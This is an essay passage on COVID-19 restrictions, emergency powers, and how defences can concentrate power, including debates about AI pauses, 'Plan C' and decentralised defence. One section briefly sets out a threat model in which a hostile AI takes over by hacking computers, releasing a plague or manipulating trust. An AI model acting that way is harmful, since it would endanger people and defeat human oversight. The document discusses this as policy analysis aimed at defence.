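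By the end of 2022, after the very contagious Omicron variant had spread through South Korea and Taiwan, each had reported roughly 600 deaths per million people, compared with about 3,000 in Italy and Britain. Most South Koreans and Taiwanese were first exposed to the virus after being vaccinated. Geography helped, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is sealed, but Britain had far more deaths per million despite also being an island.

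### Why were some countries stricter than others?

In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) found that almost 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020, even though their outbreaks, hospitals and populations differed greatly. If each government had responded only to its own outbreak, countries would have closed at different times.

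The researchers estimated that each time a country adopted a measure, the rate at which others in its region adopted it rose by about 32%. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption. Another study, *Contagious COVID-19 Policies*, found that governments also copied political peers and countries that shared their language.

Some of this copying may have been governments learning from other countries' experience. A government that had watched Lombardy's hospital wards fill had good reason to act before its own deaths rose, and Sebhatu and colleagues accept that prevention could explain the weak link with deaths. One of their results also supports the need claim. Each extra hospital bed per 1,000 people was associated with an adoption rate about 30% lower, so countries with more beds tended to wait longer.

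OECD governments followed neighbours that tightened their Covid-19 rules but not neighbours that relaxed them, according to PoliSciData's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*, which summarises *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025). The study covered January 2020 to March 2022. This small ratchet effect within a single crisis was stronger where institutions were weaker, and it may have kept some restrictions in place too long.

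Over a longer period, the size of the outbreak still explains little about how strict countries were. Redlin (2022), in *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19*, used daily data from 173 countries up to October 2021 and found that infections and vaccination together accounted for only about a third of the variation in stringency. Poorer and more autocratic countries tended to be stricter. *Drivers of COVID-19 policy stringency in 175 countries and territories* found that countries with higher health spending mostly had lighter restrictions, although in Europe they had stricter ones from March to August 2021. Average stringency was also lower where trust was higher, according to *Resilience of countries to COVID-19 correlated with trust*. Perhaps governments there could rely more on voluntary caution.

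### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both later had very high death tolls. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that neither this index nor a similar score was correlated with how fast countries detected the virus or how many people died. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests had equally discouraging results.

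The answer depends on the stage of the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined Britain and the major countries of the European Union. Early on, countries with higher index scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55). One possible reason is that the virus first reached busy, well-connected countries, which later vaccinated quickly.

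*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counted all deaths above the normal level in 59 countries, which avoided the problem of unreported Covid-19 deaths. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but mainly because rich countries had both. Among countries at a similar level of development, the link was weak. Of the index's six parts, only early detection and the general "risk environment" were significantly related to mortality. The study used scores from 2021, which may reflect some preparedness added after the pandemic began.

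All of these studies test whether preparedness saved lives, not whether it prevented lockdowns. But they suggest that an index of plans and laboratories can't predict whether a government will use them in time. Hale, Cameron-Blake and colleagues (2022) note in *What have we learned from tracking every government policy on COVID-19* that some countries with the most sophisticated health systems had "horrific levels of death". In an article on Medical Xpress (2021), Hale describes many of these as "rollercoaster" countries, where infections and restrictions kept rising and falling together. He contrasts them with South Korea and Finland, which never eliminated the virus but largely kept it from straining their hospitals.

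### How much protection would have been enough?

When nobody took precautions, each person infected with the original strain of Covid-19 infected about 3 others on average. Defences have to bring this average, the reproduction number, below 1. Suppose that air filtration prevents 40% of infections, testing and isolation prevent 30% of the rest, and masks prevent 25% of what remains. Then

$$3 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 \times 0.75 = 0.945,$$

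and the outbreak shrinks without a lockdown. Take away the filters and the figure is 1.575. To bring that down to 1, people would have to cut their contacts by a further $1 - 1/1.575$, or about 37%, and most governments would have to close things to achieve this. The percentages are illustrative, but they show that several mediocre defences can replace a lockdown, and that removing one of them can bring it back.

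At 0.945, however, the outbreak shrinks slowly. If one round of infection lasts five days, cases take about two months to halve. A government whose hospitals are already full can't wait that long. If people also cut their contacts by 37%, the figure falls to 0.6 and cases halve in about a week. The same defences help far more when cases are rare, since 100 infected arrivals would lead to only about 1,800 infections in total before the outbreak died out. So the need for a lockdown depends on when protection is in place as well as how strong it is.

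Nobody has shown that filtration would achieve 40% across a whole society. Filters do remove the virus from air, though. At Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, researchers found the virus in the air of a Covid-19 ward on all five days of testing before they switched on machines combining filters and ultraviolet light. They found none on the five days the machines ran, and found it again after turning the machines off.

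Evidence about infections is weaker. American health researchers compared 169 primary schools in Georgia in late 2020. Covid-19 was 35% less common in schools that improved ventilation by methods such as opening windows, and 48% less common in schools that also used filters. In the Italian region of Marche, classrooms with mechanical ventilation had at least 74% fewer infections, though only about 300 of more than 10,000 classrooms had such systems. Schools that invest in clean air may be more careful in other ways, so these figures could exaggerate the benefit.

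Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates viruses and bacteria by damaging their genetic material. The lamps usually shine across the top of a room, above people's heads, and air circulates through the beam. When measles spread through Philadelphia in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children caught it in classrooms with lamps, compared with more than half in classrooms without. Later school trials were less successful, probably because the children also met on buses and at home. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. When the lamps were on, 9.5% of the animals were infected, compared with 35% when they were off. A newer type, far-UVC, uses a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so it can treat the air people are breathing. In one room-sized test, it reduced airborne bacteria by about 98%.

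Randomised trials in ordinary buildings have been disappointing so far. Four Australian care homes tried ultraviolet units from 2021 to 2023. Respiratory infections were about 9% lower with the units on the main measure, a difference that could easily have been due to chance, and about 12% lower on another. A 2023 British review of 32 earlier studies of filters and ultraviolet light found no strong evidence that either prevented illness in practice.

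Both technologies clean air well, and ultraviolet light can do more than a portable filter in a large room, but people also catch viruses in places that neither covers. If clean air prevented only 12% of infections, the reproduction number in the example would be 1.39, and contacts would still have to fall by 28%. The 25% assumed for masks may also be too high. In a large trial in Bangladesh, a campaign that raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%.

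### Did vaccines end restrictions?

On average, restrictions eased as vaccination rose. Redlin found that each extra percentage point of the population fully vaccinated went with about 0.33 points less stringency, or 23 points at 70% coverage. In *Variation in Global Policy Responses to COVID-19*, Wang and Li (2023) found a link about half as strong from June 2021 to April 2022, which would mean 10 points in Europe and 12 in Asia. They also found that governments with vaccines reacted less to deaths, and that restrictions eased from March 2022 even as deaths rose. By then many people were tired of the rules, and these studies can't fully separate the effect of fatigue from that of protection.

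The economist Turner estimated that fully vaccinating half the population would do more to slow the virus than every containment policy in its most extreme form. New variants made this estimate optimistic. If 70% of people take a vaccine that prevents 80% of infections among them, a reproduction number of 3 falls to 1.3, but the Delta variant's, which was about 6, falls only to 2.6. Adding the filters, testing and masks from the earlier example lowers the Delta figure to 0.83. With only the testing and masks added, it is about 1.4, so a society with a good vaccine could still need the filters.

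Vaccines did more to prevent deaths than infections. In mid-July 2021 Britain had over 40,000 reported cases a day, not very far below January's peak of about 60,000, but fewer than 100 deaths a day instead of more than 1,200. England lifted most of its legal restrictions that month. Other countries also eased their rules once many people were vaccinated, and then partly reversed course:

| | Eased rules | Fully vaccinated | What followed |
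|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 June 2021 | over half | masks and vaccine passes returned by the end of July |
| England | 19 July 2021 | just over half | masks and passes for large events, December to January |
| Singapore | 10 August 2021 | about 70% | restaurant groups cut from five people to two in September |
| Denmark | 10 September 2021 | nearly three-quarters | passes returned in November, and cinemas and theatres closed in December |
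| South Korea | 1 November 2021 | three-quarters | early closing for restaurants from December |

None of the five ordered everyone to stay at home after that, and all had dropped most of their restrictions by the end of April 2022. Austria and the Netherlands did lock down again in late 2021, when roughly two-thirds or more of their people were vaccinated. Vaccines therefore made lockdowns rarer and shorter in most of these places, but life didn't return to near normal until more than a year after the first injections.

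### Passes and mandates

Vaccination also allowed a new kind of control, because governments could now set different rules for people who had refused protection. The Blavatnik School's tracker began recording separate policies for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. France required proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test in cafés and on long-distance trains from August 2021, and Italy required similar proof from all workers from October. Redlin lists Germany, France, Italy and Greece among the countries that made vaccination compulsory for certain professions or age groups.

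Austria went furthest. In November 2021 it confined about two million unvaccinated people to their homes except for work and essentials, and a week later it locked down everyone. A law requiring all adults to be vaccinated took effect in February 2022, with fines of up to €3,600. The government suspended it in March, before issuing any fines, and later repealed it. Omicron had weakened the case for the law, since it infected many vaccinated people and was less likely to kill them.

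The passes raised vaccination rates. Oliu-Barton and colleagues (2022) compared actual uptake with estimates of what would have happened without the passes, and found increases of 13 percentage points in France, nearly 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany. They also estimated that the French pass prevented about 4,000 deaths and kept intensive-care occupancy below the level at which the government had previously locked down. If these estimates are right, the pass replaced lockdown with a narrower form of compulsion, much as quarantine did in Taiwan. People who refused the vaccine bore nearly all the burden, while those who accepted it got their freedom back sooner.

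### China kept its lockdowns

China had its own vaccines by the end of 2020 and had fully vaccinated about nine in ten people by November 2022, but it still locked down whole cities. In spring 2022, most of Shanghai's 25 million residents were confined to their homes for around two months, and some struggled to get food. In June, officials in Zhengzhou stopped more than 1,300 people from travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits by turning the health codes on their phones red, although none of them needed to quarantine.

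China's vaccination figures obscured the fact that the people most likely to die were the least protected. Only about two-thirds of people over 80 had received two doses, and about 40% had received a booster. The government had also declined to import the more effective foreign vaccines. The remaining risk was high, and one could argue that lockdowns were still needed, but it was high largely because officials had spent nearly two years on mass testing and quarantine centres without vaccinating enough old people. Strict control probably also weakened demand for protection, because few people had been exposed to the virus.

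China's zero-Covid policy collapsed for political reasons. In late November 2022 a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Ürümqi, which had been under restrictions for more than three months, and protests spread across the country. On 7 December the government dropped most of the rules, as winter was beginning and without a vaccination drive beforehand. Estimates of deaths over the next two months range from about one million to two million. China and New Zealand had access to the same vaccine technology and both pursued elimination, but New Zealand used its lockdowns to gain time for vaccination and ended the last one in December 2021, when about 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two doses.

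### How often did governments declare and abuse emergencies?

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's, had declared a state of emergency over Covid-19. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that governments were more likely to do so when their constitution gave them more extra power in an emergency. The number of hospital beds made no difference. Their results also show declarations becoming more likely as infections rose, so their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant is too strong.

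Counting emergency declarations also misses governments that acted by decree instead. India imposed one of the world's strictest lockdowns by executive decree, without declaring an emergency or consulting parliament, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Among democracies whose constitutions gave governments few benefits from declaring an emergency, 79% of those with weak decree powers declared one, compared with 41% of those with strong decree powers.

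Bjørnskov and Voigt also collected 132 incidents in which governments arrested journalists, stopped them reporting or restricted the media in other ways. Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to do these things than governments that hadn't. But among autocracies, 52% of those whose constitutions gave generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those whose constitutions gave limited ones.

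V-Dem, the Gothenburg project that rates democracies, tracked abuses directly in 144 countries. It counted a measure as a violation only if it was clearly disproportionate, discriminatory or unnecessary, for example because it had no end date, the police enforced it violently or the government used it to sideline parliament. Ordinary lockdowns did not count. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) gives each country's worst score between March 2020 and June 2021. Thirteen countries had no violations, 30 had minor ones, 57 moderate and 44 major. Limits on the media were the most common abuse, with major ones in 98 countries.

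Most of the worst offenders were autocracies, but 35 democracies had moderate or major violations, including Belgium and the United States. The number of countries with major violations fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later, and the number with none doubled from 17 to 34. These figures are only weak evidence of a ratchet effect, at least over fifteen months. However, *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) counted 43 countries that still had emergency measures without a time limit in December 2020.

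Courts were able to check emergency powers where governments obeyed their rulings. A court in Malawi blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed parliament. El Salvador's courts ruled three times against arbitrary detention under the Covid-19 rules, but President Nayib Bukele defied the rulings and in May 2021 orchestrated a purge of the judges. Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between violations of democratic standards and reported Covid-19 deaths, so there is little sign that governments saved lives by abusing their powers.

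## When does protection itself concentrate power?

Some defences concentrate power, contrary to Buterin's hope that defence keeps it dispersed. Software that reads everyone's messages for signs of a plot gives its operators a great deal of authority, even if it saves no more lives than a classroom air filter, which gives nobody authority over the children.

### The protector who stays

Sociologist Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compares states to gangsters. "Protection" can mean the safety provided by a sturdy roof or a powerful friend, but it can also mean what a shopkeeper buys from a gangster to avoid damage that the gangster would otherwise do. Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then sells protection against it. He considers a protector legitimate if they have little control over the danger and charge no more than their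 competitors. Many European kings were racketeers by this definition, because they started the wars from which their subjects needed protection.

Tilly borrows the economic historian Frederic Lane's idea that the price of protection depends on who owns the business of providing it. Citizens would keep the price down, a monarch would charge as much as possible, and officials who ran it for themselves would keep costs high and pay themselves well. Even rulers who protect people effectively can exploit them this way, as Trujillo's hurricane relief showed.

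Some rulers did share power, because they depended on the people they protected. In later work, Tilly argued that kings had to bargain with their subjects for taxes and soldiers, and that subjects often won parliaments and legal rights in return.

### What makes protection centralise?

Some defences rely on information that would help attackers. A company that screens orders for dangerous DNA can't publish everything it looks for, so the public has to take part of the system on trust. The American phone-records programme showed how far a government can stretch the law when few outsiders know what it is doing.

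Other defences work by watching people, as Bostrom's freedom tag would. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce many different risks. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

A defence may also fail unless everyone complies. If one laboratory ignores a ban on making a lethal pathogen, the ban can fail even though every other laboratory obeys it, so somebody needs the power to inspect laboratories and punish violations. Vaccine mandates need similar powers, but a vaccination campaign can succeed even if some people refuse.

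Finally, only a few organisations may be able to provide the protection. Nielsen points out that a vaccine can become a weapon if its owners deny it to some group. Scarcity can matter even when nobody is hostile. India was supposed to supply many poorer countries with Covid-19 vaccines, but it halted most exports for much of 2021 to vaccinate its own people first.

More broadly, Nielsen argues that Bostrom's principle of differential technological development assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which shifts power towards technical experts even when the defence works perfectly. Few of the residents who can argue at a public meeting about whether to close the schools could argue about which DNA sequences a computer should flag.

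This shift isn't always a problem, since we already rely on engineers to build safe bridges. It is more worrying when the experts disagree about what counts as defence. Nielsen has heard some people call brain–computer interfaces obviously defensive because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them obviously offensive because companies or governments might use them to influence people. He therefore wants varied, independent evaluators to keep reassessing such technologies.

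### Four measures compared

| | Who operates it? | Can people decline? | What does it collect? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | building owners | rarely, but they don't have to do anything | nothing about individuals | yes, with a cheap air monitor |
| Wastewater monitoring | utilities and health agencies | not if they use the sewer | pooled traces of viruses, sometimes of drugs | mostly, where agencies publish results |
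| DNA synthesis screening | companies that make DNA | only by finding a supplier that doesn't screen | customers' identities and orders | partly, by placing test orders |
| Restricted cyber-defence models | AI developers | yes, but most people can't get access anyway | users' questions and often their code | very little |

Cleaning indoor air concentrates power the least, although almost nobody in a filtered room can opt out. Being able to decline a protection seems to matter less than what its operator learns and can do with that information.

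Wastewater monitoring produces health statistics, but it gradually becomes a search as officials take samples closer to people's homes. A sample from a city's treatment plant mixes waste from hundreds of thousands of people and identifies none of them. In August 2020 the University of Arizona sampled the sewage from a single dormitory, found the coronavirus, tested the 311 people who lived and worked there, and isolated two infected students who had no symptoms. That was good public health, but police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan have used sewage data to help track down a drug manufacturer.

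DNA synthesis suppliers screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Researchers at MIT tested this screening, with the FBI's approval, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The experiment showed that screening was weak, but also that outsiders can test it. Compulsory screening would give governments power over a small industry and its customers, and most people would never notice.

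### Who gets the best cyber-defence models?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, so it was potentially as useful to criminals as to engineers. Anthropic instead gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

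There is a good case for limiting the model to selected partners. If Google uses it to fix a flaw in its browser, billions of people receive the repair without using the model themselves. But a hospital or water company with its own ageing software benefits much less, because no partner is examining its code. Anthropic also chooses the partners, who learn about weaknesses in software that other people use. If a government then licenses such models, it gains a say in who can use them for defence.

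Repairs can be public even when access to a dangerous tool is restricted. *AI #197*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a joint statement in which eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The US government urged the same. The main standards for this encryption are public, so anyone can adopt it without the companies' permission. Mowshowitz thinks some future AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. That is a reason to restrict a dangerous tool for a while, but not to keep the repairs secret. Restricted access would concentrate less power if developers published their criteria, let applicants appeal to someone independent, and set an end date for the restriction that they could extend only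 by justifying it again.

### The case for Plan C

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities must advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company is winning it and shouldn't be the one to set the pace.

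Some critics suspected that AI companies were exaggerating the danger so that governments would reserve the technology for a few of them. Alexander (2026), a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the industry are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

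This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't settle Tilly's question. Even if their warnings are entirely honest, AI companies are building the danger they offer to guard against.

Alexander then published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if their rivals continue, that their worried employees should resign, and that worried countries should restrict AI on their own. He prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His fallback is Plan C, which Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises as follows:

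1. AI companies that take safety seriously widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the leading companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They concentrate on aligning one AI system, which means making it act in accordance with human values.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, sets out Alexander's reasoning in a rebuttal, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alexander thinks a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which things go well depend on Plan C. He thinks the most careful people ruin this fallback if they leave the most careful companies. He also believes SURA makes a global pause less likely.

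### Buterin's objection and Alexander's reply

On 28 November Buterin replied that Plan C is functionally the same as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. In both cases, people reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it first. Against Alexander, he cites an older essay in which Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for good and bad people. A lead in AI is symmetric too, since it would give a reckless company as much power as a careful one.

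According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin also expects that if everybody followed the plan, companies that all call themselves safety-focused would start treating one another's speed or weaker safeguards as threats. The pressure to stay ahead could then push them toward secrecy, tighter control and an ever narrower idea of who deserves trust.

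*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he wants a pause agreed by everyone or, failing that, by the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might not agree, but doesn't think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.

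Pace offers a different comparison, in which Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a citizens' militia arms itself to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the militia or arrest its members too?

The militia is a better comparison than the Democrats in one respect, because it offers only a promise, while an elected party has to face voters again within a few years. But Pace's story includes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and Alexander's fallback is for a world without one. If such a government existed for AI, it could enforce Plan A, and Alexander would want it to.

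### Must a company stop for good?

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacks the weakest version of the opposing view. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training runs and perhaps smaller-scale capability research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody else pauses, the company resumes training.

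A three-month trial pause answers much of Alexander's worry, because it gives up about three months of the lead and leaves most of the careful people where they are. Irving admits that such a pause isn't strictly easier to obtain than an unconditional one. The company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its example is working, and companies don't usually act on that kind of evidence.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that we may well end up relying on Plan C. However, he doubts that moderate forms of SURA would damage Plan C and expects that, on balance, they might even help it. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they appear to. That seems right about a temporary pause, but much less so about step 1 of Plan C, where the careful companies have to race.

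### Is the lead real?

Plan C works only if the careful companies have enough time to make their system safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Mowshowitz's newsletter implies that American closed models are well ahead. Both can be true if several American companies are close together and ahead of everyone else, but then they have to act together to use their lead for safety.

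Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, and B is six months ahead of the nearest company that neither of them trusts. If A and B pause together, the outsider needs eight months to reach A's present position, but if only A pauses, B gets there in two.

Racing to extend the lead also shortens the time before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose that at today's speed the careful companies in the lead would build a dangerous system in 36 months and the outsider in 42. If the leaders sprint, they might get there in 24 months, and the outsider, by copying some of their methods, in 36. The lead would double from six months to twelve, but the outsider's dangerous system would arrive six months earlier. The sprint could still be worthwhile if researchers learn far more from studying the dangerous system itself than from studying its weaker predecessors, but otherwise it would make things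 worse.

### Would rivals trust its holder?

The United States had a lead of this kind in 1945, as the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union caught up in four years, with help from spies. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the American weapons, had thought the Soviets might need as long as 20.

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take control of dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was operating. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first, and the talks failed. The American offer was generous for a great power, but Soviet leaders had to consider what the United States could do to them before it gave up its bombs.

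Plan C requires at least as much trust. Buterin's four-step summary includes no inspectors and no date for handing anything over. A rival government that expected to be powerless afterwards would have good reason to race harder, steal the technology or sabotage it, any of which would shorten the lead. A trial pause like Irving's could build some trust because the company gives up something now, while it can still spare some of its lead. Plan C does not test good faith until the last moment, when the gain from cheating would be greatest.

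### Would power be returned?

Releasing an aligned AI doesn't by itself stop another company from releasing an unaligned one a month later. To protect against that, the aligned system must either help everyone defend themselves, which is close to what Buterin wants, or stop other companies from finishing their own systems. In the second case, whoever controls the aligned system controls what everyone else may build, and cannot safely give up that power while the danger lasts.

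Tilly's kings shared power because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work and the fighting, the protector would need neither. *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that the nature of advanced AI, or of an economy built on it, may favour concentrated power and "defy any good solutions". Little binds AI companies in the meantime. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin argues that national plans for sharing AI wealth could leave most people abroad without any legally binding claim to it.

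Alexander could accept all this and still prefer Plan C, because rule by a few people might be better than extinction. Suppose the plan lowers the chance of extinction from $e_0$ to $e_1$ but raises the chance of permanent rule by a small group by $t$, and that such rule is a fraction $b$ as bad as extinction. Leaving everything else aside, the plan is worth it if

$$e_0-e_1 > bt.$$

If the plan cuts the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of permanent rule by 30 points, it is worthwhile only if such rule is less than a third as bad as extinction. Nobody knows these numbers. But if rivals don't trust the leader and race harder, $e_1$ rises and the case for the plan weakens, even for someone who would be happy to live under the winner.

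The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether rivals would trust the leader. A lead may well exist, but distrust would shorten it, and rivals have little reason to trust a leader that cannot prove it will return power. Plan C is much easier to defend as a last resort, when the careful companies already have a lead and have failed to get a wider agreement, than as a reason to race today.

### A global pause needs a protector too

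Plan A also risks concentrating power. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. The size of this risk depends on what the enforcers would have to monitor. If they had to monitor every programmer, they would need something like the freedom tag.

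A proposed "hardwired pause" would rely on monitoring chips instead. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and governments would phase out most or all of the existing ones. New chips could run approved models but would be of little practical use for training more powerful ones. The group thinks such a pause could last at least a decade if world leaders wanted one and could be confident of detecting cheating.

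Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them. Nielsen notes that ASML, a Dutch company, has an effective monopoly on the most advanced of these machines, and that in 2018 the United States pressured it to restrict sales to China. Inspectors could therefore focus on a small number of factories and data centres and leave nearly everyone else alone. But the monopoly gives whoever controls it a great deal of power, and somebody would have to decide which models the new chips may run.

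## What would decentralised defence consist of?

Buterin prefers defences meant to work with nobody in charge, unlike a pause enforced through chips. He chooses them by asking how a hostile AI could take over the world. It might hack our computers, release a plague, or persuade us to trust it or to distrust one another. He therefore concentrates on computing, biology and information. People could use AI to do the same things, so these defences would be useful even if no AI ever turned hostile.

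### Biology

Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Most people take no action at first, because filtered air already slows the virus. A day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it from one breath or from 15 minutes of room air. Within weeks, anyone can download instructions for making a vaccine with equipment found in any modern medical facility. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends two months later without any government ordering a lockdown.

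Nobody sells such a tester yet. In 2023 engineers at Washington University in St. Louis built a monitor that could detect the coronavirus in a room's air in about five minutes, but it was far too big for a pocket and could not detect other viruses.

Open vaccine designs are further along. Researchers in Texas chose not to patent Corbevax, a Covid-19 vaccine made with yeast, which many manufacturers already know how to use. India approved it in December 2021 and gave tens of millions of doses to children. However, the rollout required a large manufacturer, a regulator and an advance government order for 300 million doses. A clinic that made its own vaccine would still need someone to check each batch, because a contaminated batch could harm thousands of healthy people.

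A network of air testers also creates a privacy problem, since a record of where your tester has been also shows where you have been. Buterin's first answer is differential privacy, which adds random noise to data. Suppose a health agency collects a yes or no from each phone on whether its owner is infected. Each phone flips a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends yes or no at random. If 10% of owners are infected, about 30% of phones send a yes: 5% because it is the true answer and 25% by chance. The agency can work back from 30% to 10%, but it can't tell from a yes whether that phone's owner is infected. The noise matters more in small groups. With 1,000 phones, it would typically shift the estimated number of infections by about 27, which could hide the start of an outbreak.

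### Proving a fact without revealing the data

Buterin's other answer is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. Your friend puts both behind their back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You say whether the balls were swapped, and the two of you repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ, but never learns which ball is red.

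Software can do something similar with a date of birth. The government digitally signs a record that includes your date of birth. Your phone turns the claim "I hold a signed record, and the date on it is at least 18 years ago" into equations that only a genuine record can satisfy. The phone commits to a hidden solution, so it can't change its answers, and a website checks the equations at random points. A false solution would fail at nearly all of them. The phone also mixes in random numbers so that its answers don't reveal your name or birthday. Some government identity schemes already use a compact form of these proofs, called a ZK-SNARK, which the phone can send in a single message.

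The proof can't reveal that an official typed the wrong date in the signed record or that a 16-year-old has borrowed a parent's phone. The government also still decides who gets a record, so the technique limits what a central authority learns about people without removing its control over who can prove anything.

### Computing

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. Australian researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof has about 200,000. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later let professional hackers take over one part of a helicopter computer running seL4, and they couldn't reach the flight controls from there.

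A proof covers only what is in the specification, and it usually assumes that the hardware works as expected. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors that let one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing, even if the other program was correct.

Sandboxing limits the damage by confining each program. A modern browser runs web pages in restricted compartments, so an attacker who takes over one usually needs a second flaw to reach your files. Buterin also lists Qubes, an operating system that can keep your banking and your email on separate virtual computers.

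Older software is harder to protect. Much of it is in C, a programming language in which a small mistake can let an attacker overwrite a computer's memory. Bengio and colleagues describe DARPA's TRACTOR project, which aims to translate C automatically into Rust, a language that prevents most of these mistakes. They also mention DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The teams released their systems as open source, so a small charity could use them as freely as a bank.

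### Information

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. A simple vote would let the larger political camp win, so X looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Its software predicts how rater $u$ will score note $n$:

$$\text{score} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $f_u f_n$ is how well the rater's political viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's own helpfulness. If one side rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the viewpoint term accounts for the scores, so $i_n$ stays low and the note stays hidden.

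Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that adding a note to a post on X cut its later reposts by about 46%. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most sharing happened before the note appeared. X publishes the code and ratings behind the notes, so outsiders can check the results, but the company's owner could switch the feature off at any time.

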